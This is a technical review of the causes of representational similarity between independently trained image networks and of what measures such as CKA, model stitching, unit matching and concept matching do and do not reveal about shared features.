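Two networks that share no weights can represent images similarly for four reasons, each of which needs a separate experiment to test. The networks may process the same images through similar layers, learn to separate the same classes, or have overlapping training data or tasks. Gradient descent also tends to learn some directions before others.

| Source of agreement | Experiment that isolates it |
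|---|---|
| Images and architecture | Compare untrained networks on the same images, within and across designs |
| Labels | Train on the same images with true labels and with random ones |
| Overlap in data or task | Vary the number of shared training images, or relabel identical images |
| Training dynamics | Keep images, labels and design fixed, and vary the scale of the starting weights, the weight decay or the length of training |

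### Images and architecture

An untrained network preserves a good deal of the geometry of its input. Suppose the inputs for two images are at an angle θ, and a wide ReLU layer has independent Gaussian weights. Before centring, the cosine between the layer's responses to the two images is close to

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Two images at right angles have a cosine of 0 before the layer and 0.32 after it, while two images at 60 degrees go from 0.50 to 0.61. A second layer raises these values to 0.49 and 0.68. The layers bring all the images closer together but keep the order of the angles. The individual weights don't appear in the formula, so two wide untrained networks with different seeds have nearly the same Gram matrix. Convolution and pooling change the formula by determining which parts of two images the network compares, so networks with different designs should agree less.

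Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, found this pattern in image networks. They propose COMPASS, a score for predicting whether two pre-trained models will combine well. The score relies on mutual nearest neighbours, here called neighbour overlap, with 10 neighbours per image.

| Pair | Average neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Untrained, same design, different seeds | 0.83 |
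| Untrained, different families of networks | 0.54 |
| Pre-trained and untrained | 0.19 |

With 1,000 images, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. In untrained networks, changing the architecture family lowers the overlap from 0.83 to 0.54.

The drop to 0.19 limits how much of the agreement between trained networks can remain from before training. If a pre-trained network keeps only 19% of its untrained neighbours, those neighbours can account for an overlap of at most 0.19 with any other network. Any overlap above 0.19 must come from neighbours that appeared during training.

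Architecture may still influence the result of training. Across 21 pairs of vision families, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the overlap of the untrained networks and the overlap of the pre-trained ones. The same families appear in many pairs, so there are fewer than 21 independent observations. Families with similar designs may also have similar training.

Neighbour overlap measures only local structure, so training could preserve the broad arrangement of the images better or worse than it preserves their nearest neighbours. The evidence is mixed. CKA was fairly high between Natsume and colleagues' untrained and pre-trained ConvNeXts, but in the 2026 comparison of 162 networks, untrained networks had little in common with trained ones.

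*Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained* (2020), a conference paper, compared two versions of AlexNet with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. One untrained version matched the brain data better than the standard trained AlexNet did, and better than the same version after training with or without labels. The paper doesn't measure how similar two networks are, and it covers only two variants of one design. Still, its result is a good reason to check that an untrained network doesn't produce the same match before attributing a match to training.

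### Labels and neural collapse

A classifier's last layer can separate the classes only if the layer before it places them apart. When training continues long after the network fits its training images, this requirement can determine almost the whole geometry of that last hidden layer. The representations of each class's images contract towards their average, and the class averages move towards equal distances from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse.

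In a fully collapsed network trained on C classes of equal size, the cosine between any two centred class averages is −1/(C − 1). With ten classes and averages scaled to length 1, the Gram matrix has an entry of 1 for two images of the same class and −1/9 for two images of different classes. These entries depend only on the labels, so any two fully collapsed networks trained on the same labels have a CKA of 1, whatever their designs or starting weights, even if one recognises dogs by their ears and the other by their fur.

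The table has nine equal non-zero eigenvalues, close to the ten or so shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found in networks with different seeds. Real networks usually don't collapse fully, especially on test images, where cats may remain closer to dogs than to lorries.

If two networks instead learn separate sets of random labels, full collapse produces two unrelated groupings of the images. The expected CKA on the training images is then 9/(n − 1), or about 0.0002 for 50,000 images. Collapse therefore makes networks similar only when their labels agree, so any larger similarity between these two networks must have another source.

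### What networks learn from random labels

If X holds a layer's inputs and M its weights, the responses before the ReLU are XM and their Gram matrix is X(MMᵀ)Xᵀ, so the weights affect this geometry only through MMᵀ. When the weights average zero, MMᵀ is proportional to their covariance. Two layers with the same inputs and the same weight covariance therefore have the same geometry before the ReLU, even if no unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

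Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that images alone can determine the principal directions of this covariance in the first layer. They assumed that the inputs form a centred Gaussian cloud and that the starting weights have no preferred direction. The argument relies on symmetry, and is easiest to follow when every principal component has a different variance:

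1. Reflecting the cloud along one of its principal components leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.
2. Random labels are unrelated to the inputs, so the reflection also leaves the distribution of labelled examples unchanged.
3. Reflecting the starting weights in the same way doesn't change their distribution either.
4. Gradient descent on reflected inputs, from reflected starting weights, produces reflected final weights.
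5. The distribution of final weights must therefore be the same before and after the reflection. A correlation between the weights along two components would change sign, so it has to be zero.

The weights therefore have the same principal directions as the data, regardless of the seed or the particular random labels. Step 2 fails for true labels, but Maennel and colleagues still found close alignment between the weights and the data when they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels. They attribute this to the small patch that each first-layer filter covers, since a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the class.

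The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are along each direction. In the experiments, the spread of the weights along a direction first rose with the variance of the data in that direction and then fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without a formal argument, that the network learns faster along directions with more variance, but that training limits the directions with the most variance because they would otherwise dominate the rest.

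They also built filters directly from the principal components of each layer's input, without using labels. After 100 steps of training on true labels, a small network with three such layers reached 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% when it started from random weights. The structure of the images thus provides a useful start, but most of the advantage was gone after 1,000 steps, when the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

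In later layers, random labels can be harmful. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on new images. The first round of training sped up the second in some settings but slowed it down in others, because many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they rarely responded to the new images.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) extended the comparison of weights to deeper layers of VGG-type networks. Each convolutional weight has a position within a small filter and applies to one channel, which is one of the maps the layer receives. The leading patterns across positions were much the same for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for true and random labels. Guth and Ménard therefore froze a set of these patterns and trained only the weights that combine channels.

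Channel numbering doesn't correspond across networks, so the weights were first aligned using the rotation that best mapped one network's activations onto the other's. The covariances of the aligned weights were then compared on a scale where 0 is the similarity to a randomly rotated copy and 1 is about the highest similarity that the limited number of units allows.

Networks trained on different sets of natural images, including two trained on separate halves of a group of ImageNet classes chosen at random, had similar channel weights over a range of layers. The similarity decreased with depth. Networks trained on true labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to networks trained on random labels, but networks trained on different random labels were highly similar to each other up to the fifth layer.

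True labels change what networks share, but two networks trained on different sets of random labels can still have similar representations over several layers. The two sets of labels have nothing in common except that the networks have to memorise them, so this similarity must come from the images, the network design and the training procedure.

The low score between true and random labels may overstate the difference. The rotation fits well only if the two networks' activations have similar geometry. Where they don't, the comparison uses poorly matched coordinates, which lowers the measured similarity of the weights as well. The same problem could explain some of the decline with depth.

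### Overlap in data and task

Changing the dataset usually changes both the images and the classes. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. In one experiment, they trained pairs of ResNet-18s on the same classes, using training sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their images. In another, they varied the number of shared classes, and the number of shared images rose with it.

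The third experiment used a purpose-made dataset in which every picture contains a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks trained on the same pictures, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest level of task overlap, both had to identify the shape, digit and colour together. The CKA values in the table come from straight lines fitted to the results.

| What the networks shared | Test images | CKA at lowest overlap | CKA at highest overlap |
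|---|---|---|---|
| More training images, same classes | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| More training images, same classes | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| More classes and images | CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| More classes and images (trained on CIFAR-100) | handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| More of the labelling, identical images | shapes and digits | 0.01 | 0.65 |

In the first row, networks that shared no training images scored 0.45, compared with 0.57 for networks that differed only in their seed. Training on the same images therefore adds fairly little to the similarity when the classes and the kind of image are already the same.

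More surprisingly, the last row shows that two networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures, had almost no similarity when one learned shapes and the other digits. Neural collapse predicts this if every shape appears equally often with every digit. Grouping the pictures by shape then gives no information about their digits, so CKA between the two collapsed geometries is 0.

The rise to 0.65 is harder to interpret because the number of classes grew with the overlap, from 8 and 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Networks trained on fine-grained tasks may have more similar representations whether or not the tasks overlap. Comparing pairs in which both networks learned shapes with pairs in which one learned shapes and the other learned digits would keep the number of classes nearly constant.

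On CIFAR-100, networks that shared more classes had lower CKA. Li and colleagues attribute this to features spreading out more when the overlap is high, based on two-dimensional maps of the activations. A larger spread can't be the whole explanation, because CKA doesn't change when all the responses grow by the same factor. On TinyImageNet, CKA barely changed with the number of shared classes.

They also ranked the three kinds of overlap by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about CKA. It was 0.36 for data, 0.57 for task and 0.75 for both together. This is weak evidence that sharing both makes networks most alike. Mutual information counts a fall in CKA as much as a rise, so the CIFAR-100 exception adds to the total, and the figure for task alone comes from a different dataset. All the pairs also had the same architecture, so the study doesn't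 show whether a shared task would make AlexNet and VGG as similar as these pairs.

### Why the widest directions come first

A linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds it without any ReLUs, is simple enough to show how the order of learning arises. Along a principal component with variance λ, the encoder multiplies an image's position by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w. The reconstruction is perfect when their product u = ew equals 1. If both start small and equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

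du/dt = 2λu(1 − u)

The product grows along an S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to the variance. Starting from u = 0.001, a component with a variance of 10 reaches 0.5 at time 0.35. A component with a variance of 1 has only reached 0.002 by then, and doesn't reach 0.5 until time 3.5. So for a while, with every seed, the hidden layer represents almost only the direction of highest variance in the data.

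In a classifier, the labels also affect what the network learns. In 2014, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the learning equations for deep linear networks whose inputs have equal variance in every direction. These networks learn a direction faster when it is more strongly related to the outputs. A network can therefore ignore a high-variance direction, such as overall brightness, if it doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

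Learning order alone doesn't guarantee lasting agreement between networks. In the autoencoder, every component eventually reaches u = 1, so the widest direction loses its early dominance unless training stops first. An image classifier is more likely to preserve that dominance, because once a few wide directions separate the classes, the remaining error is too small to drive much learning of the narrower ones. This may explain why networks agree mostly on their dominant structure, but the mathematics covers only linear networks.

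### When Gram matrices agree across runs

Two networks can learn the same components and still weight them differently. In the autoencoder, an encoder weight of e = 2 and a decoder weight of w = 0.5 reconstruct an image as well as e = 1 and w = 1, but they make the hidden layer's variance along the component four times as large. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves when training removes this freedom and when it doesn't.

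Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference e² − w² stays at the value set by the starting weights. Each step changes e in proportion to w and w in proportion to e, so e² and w² rise or fall by equal amounts. The network ends with e² = 3.30 if the difference is 3, and with e² = 1 if it is 0.

Suppose the data have two components with a variance of 1 each. One network starts with differences of 3 and 0, and the other with 0 and 3. Both end up reconstructing every image perfectly, but their hidden variances are 3.30 and 1 in one network and 1 and 3.30 in the other. CKA is

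(3.30 + 3.30) / (3.30² + 1²) = 0.55

Subspace overlap at k = 2 is 1. More training images would change neither score.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this freedom by favouring the smallest e² + w² that still performs the task, which occurs when e and w are equal. Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights has the same effect. The theorems cover both cases for whole layers. They also cover a separate model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related examples close together and others further apart.

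| Setting | Do the Gram matrices agree? |
|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, gradient flow, independent random starts | No: CKA stays below 1, however much data there is |
| Linear autoencoder with weight decay | Yes, as the training samples grow |
| Linear autoencoder with tied weights | Yes, as the training samples grow |
| Contrastive model, same objective | Yes, as the training samples grow |
| Contrastive model, two particular objectives | No: the order of the distances agrees, but CKA tends to a limit below 1 |

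The autoencoder results assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the contrastive results assume a finite set of inputs with a specific rule for pairing them. In the last row, one network's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's, so images have the same neighbours in both networks, but the distances between far-apart images differ.

Experiments within these assumptions mostly matched the theorems. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of autoencoders at any finite sample size reached a CKA of 0.99. With weight decay, tied weights or very small starting weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

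Nonlinear image networks fitted the theory less well. Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic counterpart of CIFAR-10, and recorded their predictions in advance. As predicted, weight decay made distances in the layer they studied agree in all 96 pairs of networks at 250,000 images. Unexpectedly, neighbours also agreed in all 96 pairs without weight decay. With the two contrastive objectives, all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbours, although the theorem predicts agreement.

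Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet with weight decay, and Simonyan and Zisserman did the same for VGG. This should at least discourage arbitrary differences in scale between layers. It doesn't imply that the two networks' Gram matrices agree, because both networks use ReLUs and the theorems don't compare architectures.

### Shared subspaces of weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers. They report that among models with the same architecture, each layer's weights lie mostly in the same small subspace, largely regardless of the starting weights or the training data.

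Their theorem shows only that when many tasks are drawn at random and a model is trained on each, the leading k-dimensional subspace of the learned functions approaches the true one as the number of tasks grows and the error on each task shrinks. The estimate is more stable when the gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue is large.

Any collection of models has a leading subspace, even if the models have little in common. If a thousand directions were equally important, the top ten would carry only 1% of the variance, however accurately we located them. Kaushik and colleagues say that the theorem concerns only estimation, and they treat universality as an empirical claim. The theorem doesn't prove that the remaining variance is small, so it doesn't prove that a low-dimensional shared subspace exists.

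The step from functions to weights also requires that the models stay close enough to one set of pre-trained weights for a linear approximation to work. It therefore assumes that the models inherit from the same weights, and it doesn't cover the several collections in the paper that contain networks trained from scratch. The paper also notes that it has no method for comparing subspaces across architectures, so its results don't directly show whether AlexNet and VGG converge.

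## What shared geometry shows about features and computation

A high CKA between a pre-trained and a from-scratch network shows that the same broad groups of images lie far apart in both. It does not show that the networks recognise pictures in the same way or learned the same features. Those claims need separate tests, which networks with a high CKA sometimes fail and networks with a low CKA sometimes pass.

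### Joining the halves of two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter freezes the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, then trains one small layer to connect them. In convolutional networks this is usually a 1-by-1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of B's maps at each position but can't combine different positions. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus A's own error. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced a version of this method in 2015 and found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet.

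Without the joining layer, even a copy of A with its units reordered would fail the test. But the joining layer has to stay simple, or it could learn to recognise the images itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested for this with an untrained network as the lower half. The penalty was high, especially for joins at late layers, so the joining layer could not make up for features that the lower half lacked.

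They then joined pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed, using six network designs. Wherever they placed the join, the error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they joined a ResNet-50 trained with labels to others that had learned their features without labels, and the error rose by at most about 5 points. CKA was much less consistent. In a smaller pair trained on CIFAR-10, one with labels and one without, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the error never rose by more than 3 points.

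The two invented cases from earlier show how this can happen. In case (b), two networks have the same ten directions. Each has an eigenvalue of 100 on one direction and 10 on the others, but the direction with 100 differs between them. CKA is only 0.26, yet a linear joining layer can multiply one direction by √10 and divide another by √10, so that the upper half receives exactly the responses it was trained on. In case (a), the networks share only their widest direction. CKA is 0.92, but no linear layer can supply the other nine directions. The joined network would still separate animals from vehicles, but it would fail at any task that depends on the other nine.

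Stitching also ignores units that do nothing useful. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 units that output random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a joining layer can give the noise a weight of zero. Unlike CKA, stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When they joined the lower half of a network trained on 25,000 images to the upper half of one trained on 10,000, the combined network was more accurate than the one trained on 10,000.

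The same method helps show where networks trained on broad categories lose finer distinctions. Feng and colleagues had found that two networks trained only to separate animals from vehicles had a CKA of 0.96 but often disagreed about the ten original classes. In a similar experiment, Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of a network trained on two groups to the upper layers of an ordinary ten-class network. The first half of the layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, so the finer distinctions must be lost in later layers.

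### When stitching improves as CKA falls

Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the joining layer. In direct matching, they chose the linear map that brought the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's. In task matching, they trained the map so that the joined network gave the right outputs. Task matching did better, and on ResNet-20 it recovered nearly all of the second network's accuracy in most layers. It did worst at the join after the first convolutional layer, where it reached 80%.

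Task matching started from the map that direct matching had found. As the joined network improved, CKA between the transformed activations and the ones they replaced fell. Training moved the activations to places that the upper layers could use, even though the overall arrangement of the images became less like the original.

In a further test, they joined a network to itself and trained the joining layer to lower CKA while keeping accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. Matching two separate networks gave an average CKA of 0.92 for the ResNets and 0.88 for a ten-layer design. A network can therefore work with an altered version of its own representation that is less similar to the original than another network's representation after matching.

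Two sets of activations can have the same geometry without being interchangeable. Randomly rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at exactly 1, but the next layer will usually fail on the rotated activations unless a joining layer first reverses the rotation.

If the from-scratch X-ray networks of Neyshabur and colleagues could be joined with little penalty, the near-zero CKA between them would be weak evidence about whether one network can use the other's features.

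### What the joining layer can hide

A low stitching penalty is still only limited evidence that two networks rely on the same features. Suppose one network recognises dogs by their ears and another by their fur. In ordinary photographs, a dog's ears and fur appear together, so a joining layer can connect the second network's fur detector to the part of the first network that normally receives input from an ear detector. The joined network will be accurate, although its two halves rely on different features. Pictures of shaved dogs, or of dog-shaped objects without fur, would reveal the difference.

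*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises a related objection, that a joining layer trained on outputs can be too forgiving because it can exploit irregularities in how the upper network makes its decisions. Direct matching can be too strict because it penalises differences that the later layers ignore. The paper's compromise is to train the joining layer so that every layer from the join to the penultimate one responds as it does in the original network.

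In the dogs example, even this would not be enough if the ears and fur always appeared together in the test images. The upper layers would then respond normally only because the two coincided, so the choice of images matters as much as the choice of joining layer.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links the two kinds of test mathematically by showing that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the stitched network will perform well on every task, as case (a) shows.

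### Why function does not fix geometry

Two networks can give the same output for every possible image and still have hidden layers with different geometry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that this can happen even in networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU.

If there is no ReLU between the hidden responses and the output weights, the weights can undo any invertible linear map of those responses and keep the output the same. The Gram matrix still generally changes unless the map is a rotation or reflection. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it.

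A network's hidden representations can vary a great deal without changing how well it solves a task. Braun and colleagues used a task in which the network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. The Gram matrix of these representations had plenty of structure, but none of it came from the hierarchy.

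The solutions fall into four types, depending on what is kept small besides the training error. Size is measured as the sum of squared entries.

| Solution | What it also keeps as small as possible | Do the training data fix the Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | No |
| Least-squares | the overall map from input to output | No |
| Minimum representation norm | the hidden responses and the output weights | Yes |
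| Minimum weight norm | the weights of both layers | Yes |

The constraints in the last two rows restore the link between function and geometry, up to rotation, but they lead to different geometries. In the hierarchy task, keeping the hidden responses small gave a Gram matrix that followed the hierarchy, while keeping the weights small gave one that mixed the hierarchy with input statistics.

Two linear autoencoders can compute the same function with different hidden geometry. For example, consider images with one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1. In the network with the smallest weights, the hidden layer keeps those variances. In the network with the smallest hidden responses and output weights, each hidden variance is proportional to the square root of the original, so the ratio of the largest variance to the others falls from 100 to 10. Both networks reproduce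 every image perfectly, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.77.

This freedom also affects common ways of comparing networks. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, one network's hidden layer could accurately predict another's even when the two computed different functions, provided the first was a least-squares solution with plenty of unneeded information. Predictions in the other direction could fail even when both networks computed the same function. RSA between least-squares solutions to different tasks moved in and out of statistical significance as the weights changed, even though the outputs stayed fixed.

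One explanation for why trained networks so often have similar geometry is that some solutions are more robust than others. Braun and colleagues found that resistance to noise in the weights forces the geometry to reflect the task, while resistance to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. Noise in the output weights does more damage when the hidden responses are large, and noise in the first layer's weights does more damage when the output weights are large. A network that tolerates both kinds of noise has to keep these quantities small, which removes most of the freedom in its geometry. Their simulations suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear networks.

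### The same problem with ReLUs

Theiss and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They studied weight changes that leave the output unchanged for every input, and showed that these changes affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing one of these steps.

Adding a unit, for example, can change a layer's geometry without changing the network's output. In the dog, wolf and car example, the first network's layer has two units. If we add a third that responds with 20 to the dog, 0 to the wolf and 10 to the car, and set all its outgoing weights to zero, the output can't change because nothing downstream receives the new unit's response. But the new unit's responses vary so much that the dog and wolf are now further apart than either is from the car, and CKA between the original layer and the enlarged one is 0.14.

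The Gram matrix of any such network is the sum of an essential part, from features that the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from features that have no net effect on the output. Widening a layer leaves more room for auxiliary features, so the range of possible similarity scores grows until it reaches a limit. That limit depends on the images and the activation function, but not on what the network computes.

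The range of possible geometries can be very wide. If each input image contains at least as many numbers as there are test images, then for almost any set of images, some version of the network has a Gram matrix with an almost perfect positive correlation with any chosen target, and another version has one with an almost perfect negative correlation. (This is the correlation between off-diagonal entries of the uncentred matrices, not CKA.) A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so most image sets in this literature meet the condition. However, the proof guarantees the full range for 1,000 images only when the layer has about 499,500 more units than the function needs, far more than the 4,096 units in AlexNet's fully connected layers.

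These statements describe networks that could exist, but ordinary training may never produce most of them. In the example above, the third unit receives no error signal as long as its outgoing weights stay at zero, so weight decay steadily shrinks its incoming weights. Theiss and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, the version of a network with the smallest total weights has no auxiliary part, and that each essential feature counts in the Gram matrix according to its contribution to the output.

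That result is the best theoretical reason to infer computation from geometry, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer and the smallest possible weights. AlexNet and VGG have many layers and were trained with weight decay, which does not guarantee the smallest possible weights.

The timing of convergence is another reason for caution. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, followed pairs of VGGs and ResNets with different seeds through training. They measured agreement after rotating one network's representations to best match the other's, and found that most of it was present after the first pass through the data, when accuracy was still well below its peak. They attribute this early agreement mainly to the images, the architecture and the early course of training. Geometry that two networks share before they can do the task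 well can't be evidence that they later solve it in the same way. However, Kapoor and colleagues accept that their measures may miss small changes that matter for the task.

### Do the units match?

CKA can't show whether individual units in two networks respond to the same features, because rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the score. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds only to ears and another that responds only to wheels. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees can replace them with two units that each respond to a mixture of ears and wheels, but the CKA between the original and rotated layers is still 1.

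Li and colleagues matched the units of AlexNet-type networks one to one and found that many had no close partner. They therefore tried two looser kinds of match. The first predicted each unit from a small number of units in the other network, and the second grouped units from both networks into clusters that span similar subspaces. The first method often converged to poor solutions, so they used it only on the lowest layers.

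Csiszárik and colleagues later avoided this problem by starting from the best least-squares map. They then pushed most of the entries in the joining layer to zero, so that each unit could depend on only a few units in the other network. Once about 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, accuracy dropped sharply with direct matching, but task matching still found a useful correspondence. The networks' units therefore correspond to some extent in small groups, but a one-to-one match would lose a lot.

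Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of matching networks in the same layers: reordering the units, rotating the responses, and applying an arbitrary linear map. They scored each by the correlation between the two networks' responses after the best match of that kind. Rotation scored nearly as high as the linear map, so most of the similarity was in the geometry, and aligning the networks took little stretching. Reordering scored lower.

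To measure how much of the reordering score came from the individual units, they randomly rotated one network's activations and matched the units again. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the layers of networks trained on ImageNet.

| Design | Original units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
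| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

On ImageNet, rotation lowered the score in every layer, so networks with different seeds agree on individual units more than their shared geometry alone would explain. But the scores were still far from zero after rotation. If a single component carried all of a layer's variance, every unit would follow that component, and any unit in one network would perfectly match any unit in the other. A high reordering score is therefore evidence of matching units only when compared with the score after rotation.

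The geometry of vision transformers also agreed well across seeds, but the random rotation made no detectable difference to their reordering score. There was therefore no sign that these networks share units.

### Do the concepts match?

A feature doesn't have to belong to a single unit, so a failure to match units leaves open whether two networks represent the same properties of an image. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare networks by groups of image patches that produce similar activations, which they call concepts. Their method, RSVC, has four steps:

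1. Take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut them into patches and record the activations for each patch.
2. Approximate the activation matrix as UW, where U has ten columns. Each column is a concept and gives its strength in every patch.
3. Predict each column of U from the other network's activations, using a regression that favours a small number of units.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the actual ones.

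To check the method, they trained two ResNet-18s to identify birds in pictures, some of which had a small pink square added. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a single species, the common eider, and on no others. For the other, it appeared on half of all the pictures, so it was useless as a clue. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. RSVC found a concept for the pink square in the first network. The second network's activations could not predict that concept at all, but they predicted two of the first network's other concepts very well.

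In networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, most concepts had similarity scores above about 0.6. But in three of the four pairs of networks, some concepts that contributed substantially to one network's decisions had only low or medium scores. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. A regression predicting that concept from a small vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and gym equipment and too weakly to people.

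A low correlation might not matter if it came from images where the concept plays no role. To test this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's strengths with the values predicted from the other network, rebuilt the activations and reran the classifier. The classifier's outputs changed more when the concept was important and the prediction was poor, and didn't change when the concept was unimportant.

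This method comes much closer than CKA to testing for shared features, and it identifies what differs. But step 3 uses a regression, so like the universality scores described earlier, it shows that a concept can be recovered from the other network, not that the concept has the same influence there. Step 2 is approximate, and its error varies between networks. None of the pairs included AlexNet or VGG.

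### Changing the units while CKA stays the same

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) varied how specialised a network's units were. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 seeds in each of two conditions. In one condition, an extra term in the training objective made units that preferred the same digit respond more similarly, so that units became specialised. In the other, units could respond to several digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% in both conditions.

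| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The measure in the second row represents each unit as a point based on its responses, then compares the distances among units in one network with those in another. This measure fell by almost half, while CKA did not change. The specialist networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits.

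With digits, shared class structure alone could keep the CKA score high whatever the individual units do. The difference on blurred digits is statistically significant but small. The experiment, presented at a workshop, therefore clearly shows that CKA can miss a change in organisation, but it does not measure how often this happens in large image networks.

Bertram and colleagues conclude that CKA describes how well a group of units can be read out for a given set of images, but that CKA alone can't determine how the units are organised. In recordings from the mouse visual system, they found that a random 5% of the neurons gave a CKA close to that of the whole population, which leaves the role of the other 95% undetermined.

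### Small features that matter

A feature can affect the output strongly and still contribute almost nothing to CKA. Suppose two networks each have two components, with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.5. In both, the first separates animals from vehicles. The second separates pets from wild animals in one network and indoor from outdoor scenes in the other, and these two distinctions are unrelated. CKA is

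(10 × 10) / (10² + 0.5²) = 0.998

The first network can make the difference between pets and wild animals as important as the difference between animals and vehicles by using outgoing weights about 4.5 times as large, but the second can't distinguish pets from wild animals at all.

In case (b), by contrast, CKA was low even though both networks represented the same ten distinctions. So even a nearly perfect or very low CKA score doesn't establish whether two networks have the same features.

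Learned representations divide their variance unevenly in this way. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs at once. Even after a network had learned all of them, some features accounted for much more of the variance in its representation than others. A feature's share depended on how complex it was, how early the network learned it and how common it was in the training data, among other things.

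*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, explains that networks tend to learn simple features first and that features learned early tend to dominate. Training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap between the hard and simple features but didn't remove it, so the order of learning isn't the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another.

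This matters for pre-training because a pre-trained network that is then trained on a target dataset learns features in a different order from one that starts with random weights. The two networks might end up with the same features but give each a different amount of variance, which would lower CKA. They might also share the simple features that dominate the score but differ in the complex ones. CKA can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the earlier deletion test by Ding and colleagues suggests that the second is a practical concern.

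If a linear classifier can detect a small feature in both layers, both networks represent it. To find out whether they use it, the experimenter has to remove or change it in each layer and check whether the outputs change in the same way.

### Which test fits which claim

The table assumes that two networks have a high CKA, well above the null scores and untrained baselines described earlier.

| Claim about the two networks | Does shared dominant geometry support it? | A better test |
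|---|---|---|
| They place the same broad groups of images far apart | Yes, for the images tested | Repeat the comparison on other image sets |
| They give the same answers | Weakly | Compare their predictions image by image, including on unfamiliar images |
| One can use the other's representation | Partly, for tasks that depend on the widest directions | Stitching with a simple joining layer and an untrained control |
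| They carry out the same computation | No | Change the same feature in both and compare the effects on later layers and outputs |
| Their individual units match | No | Match units one to one, then repeat after a random rotation |
| They have learned the same concepts | Only for concepts that dominate the variance | Match concepts, then replace one network's values with those predicted from the other |
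| They share a particular small feature | No | Read the feature from both layers with a linear classifier, then remove it and check the outputs |
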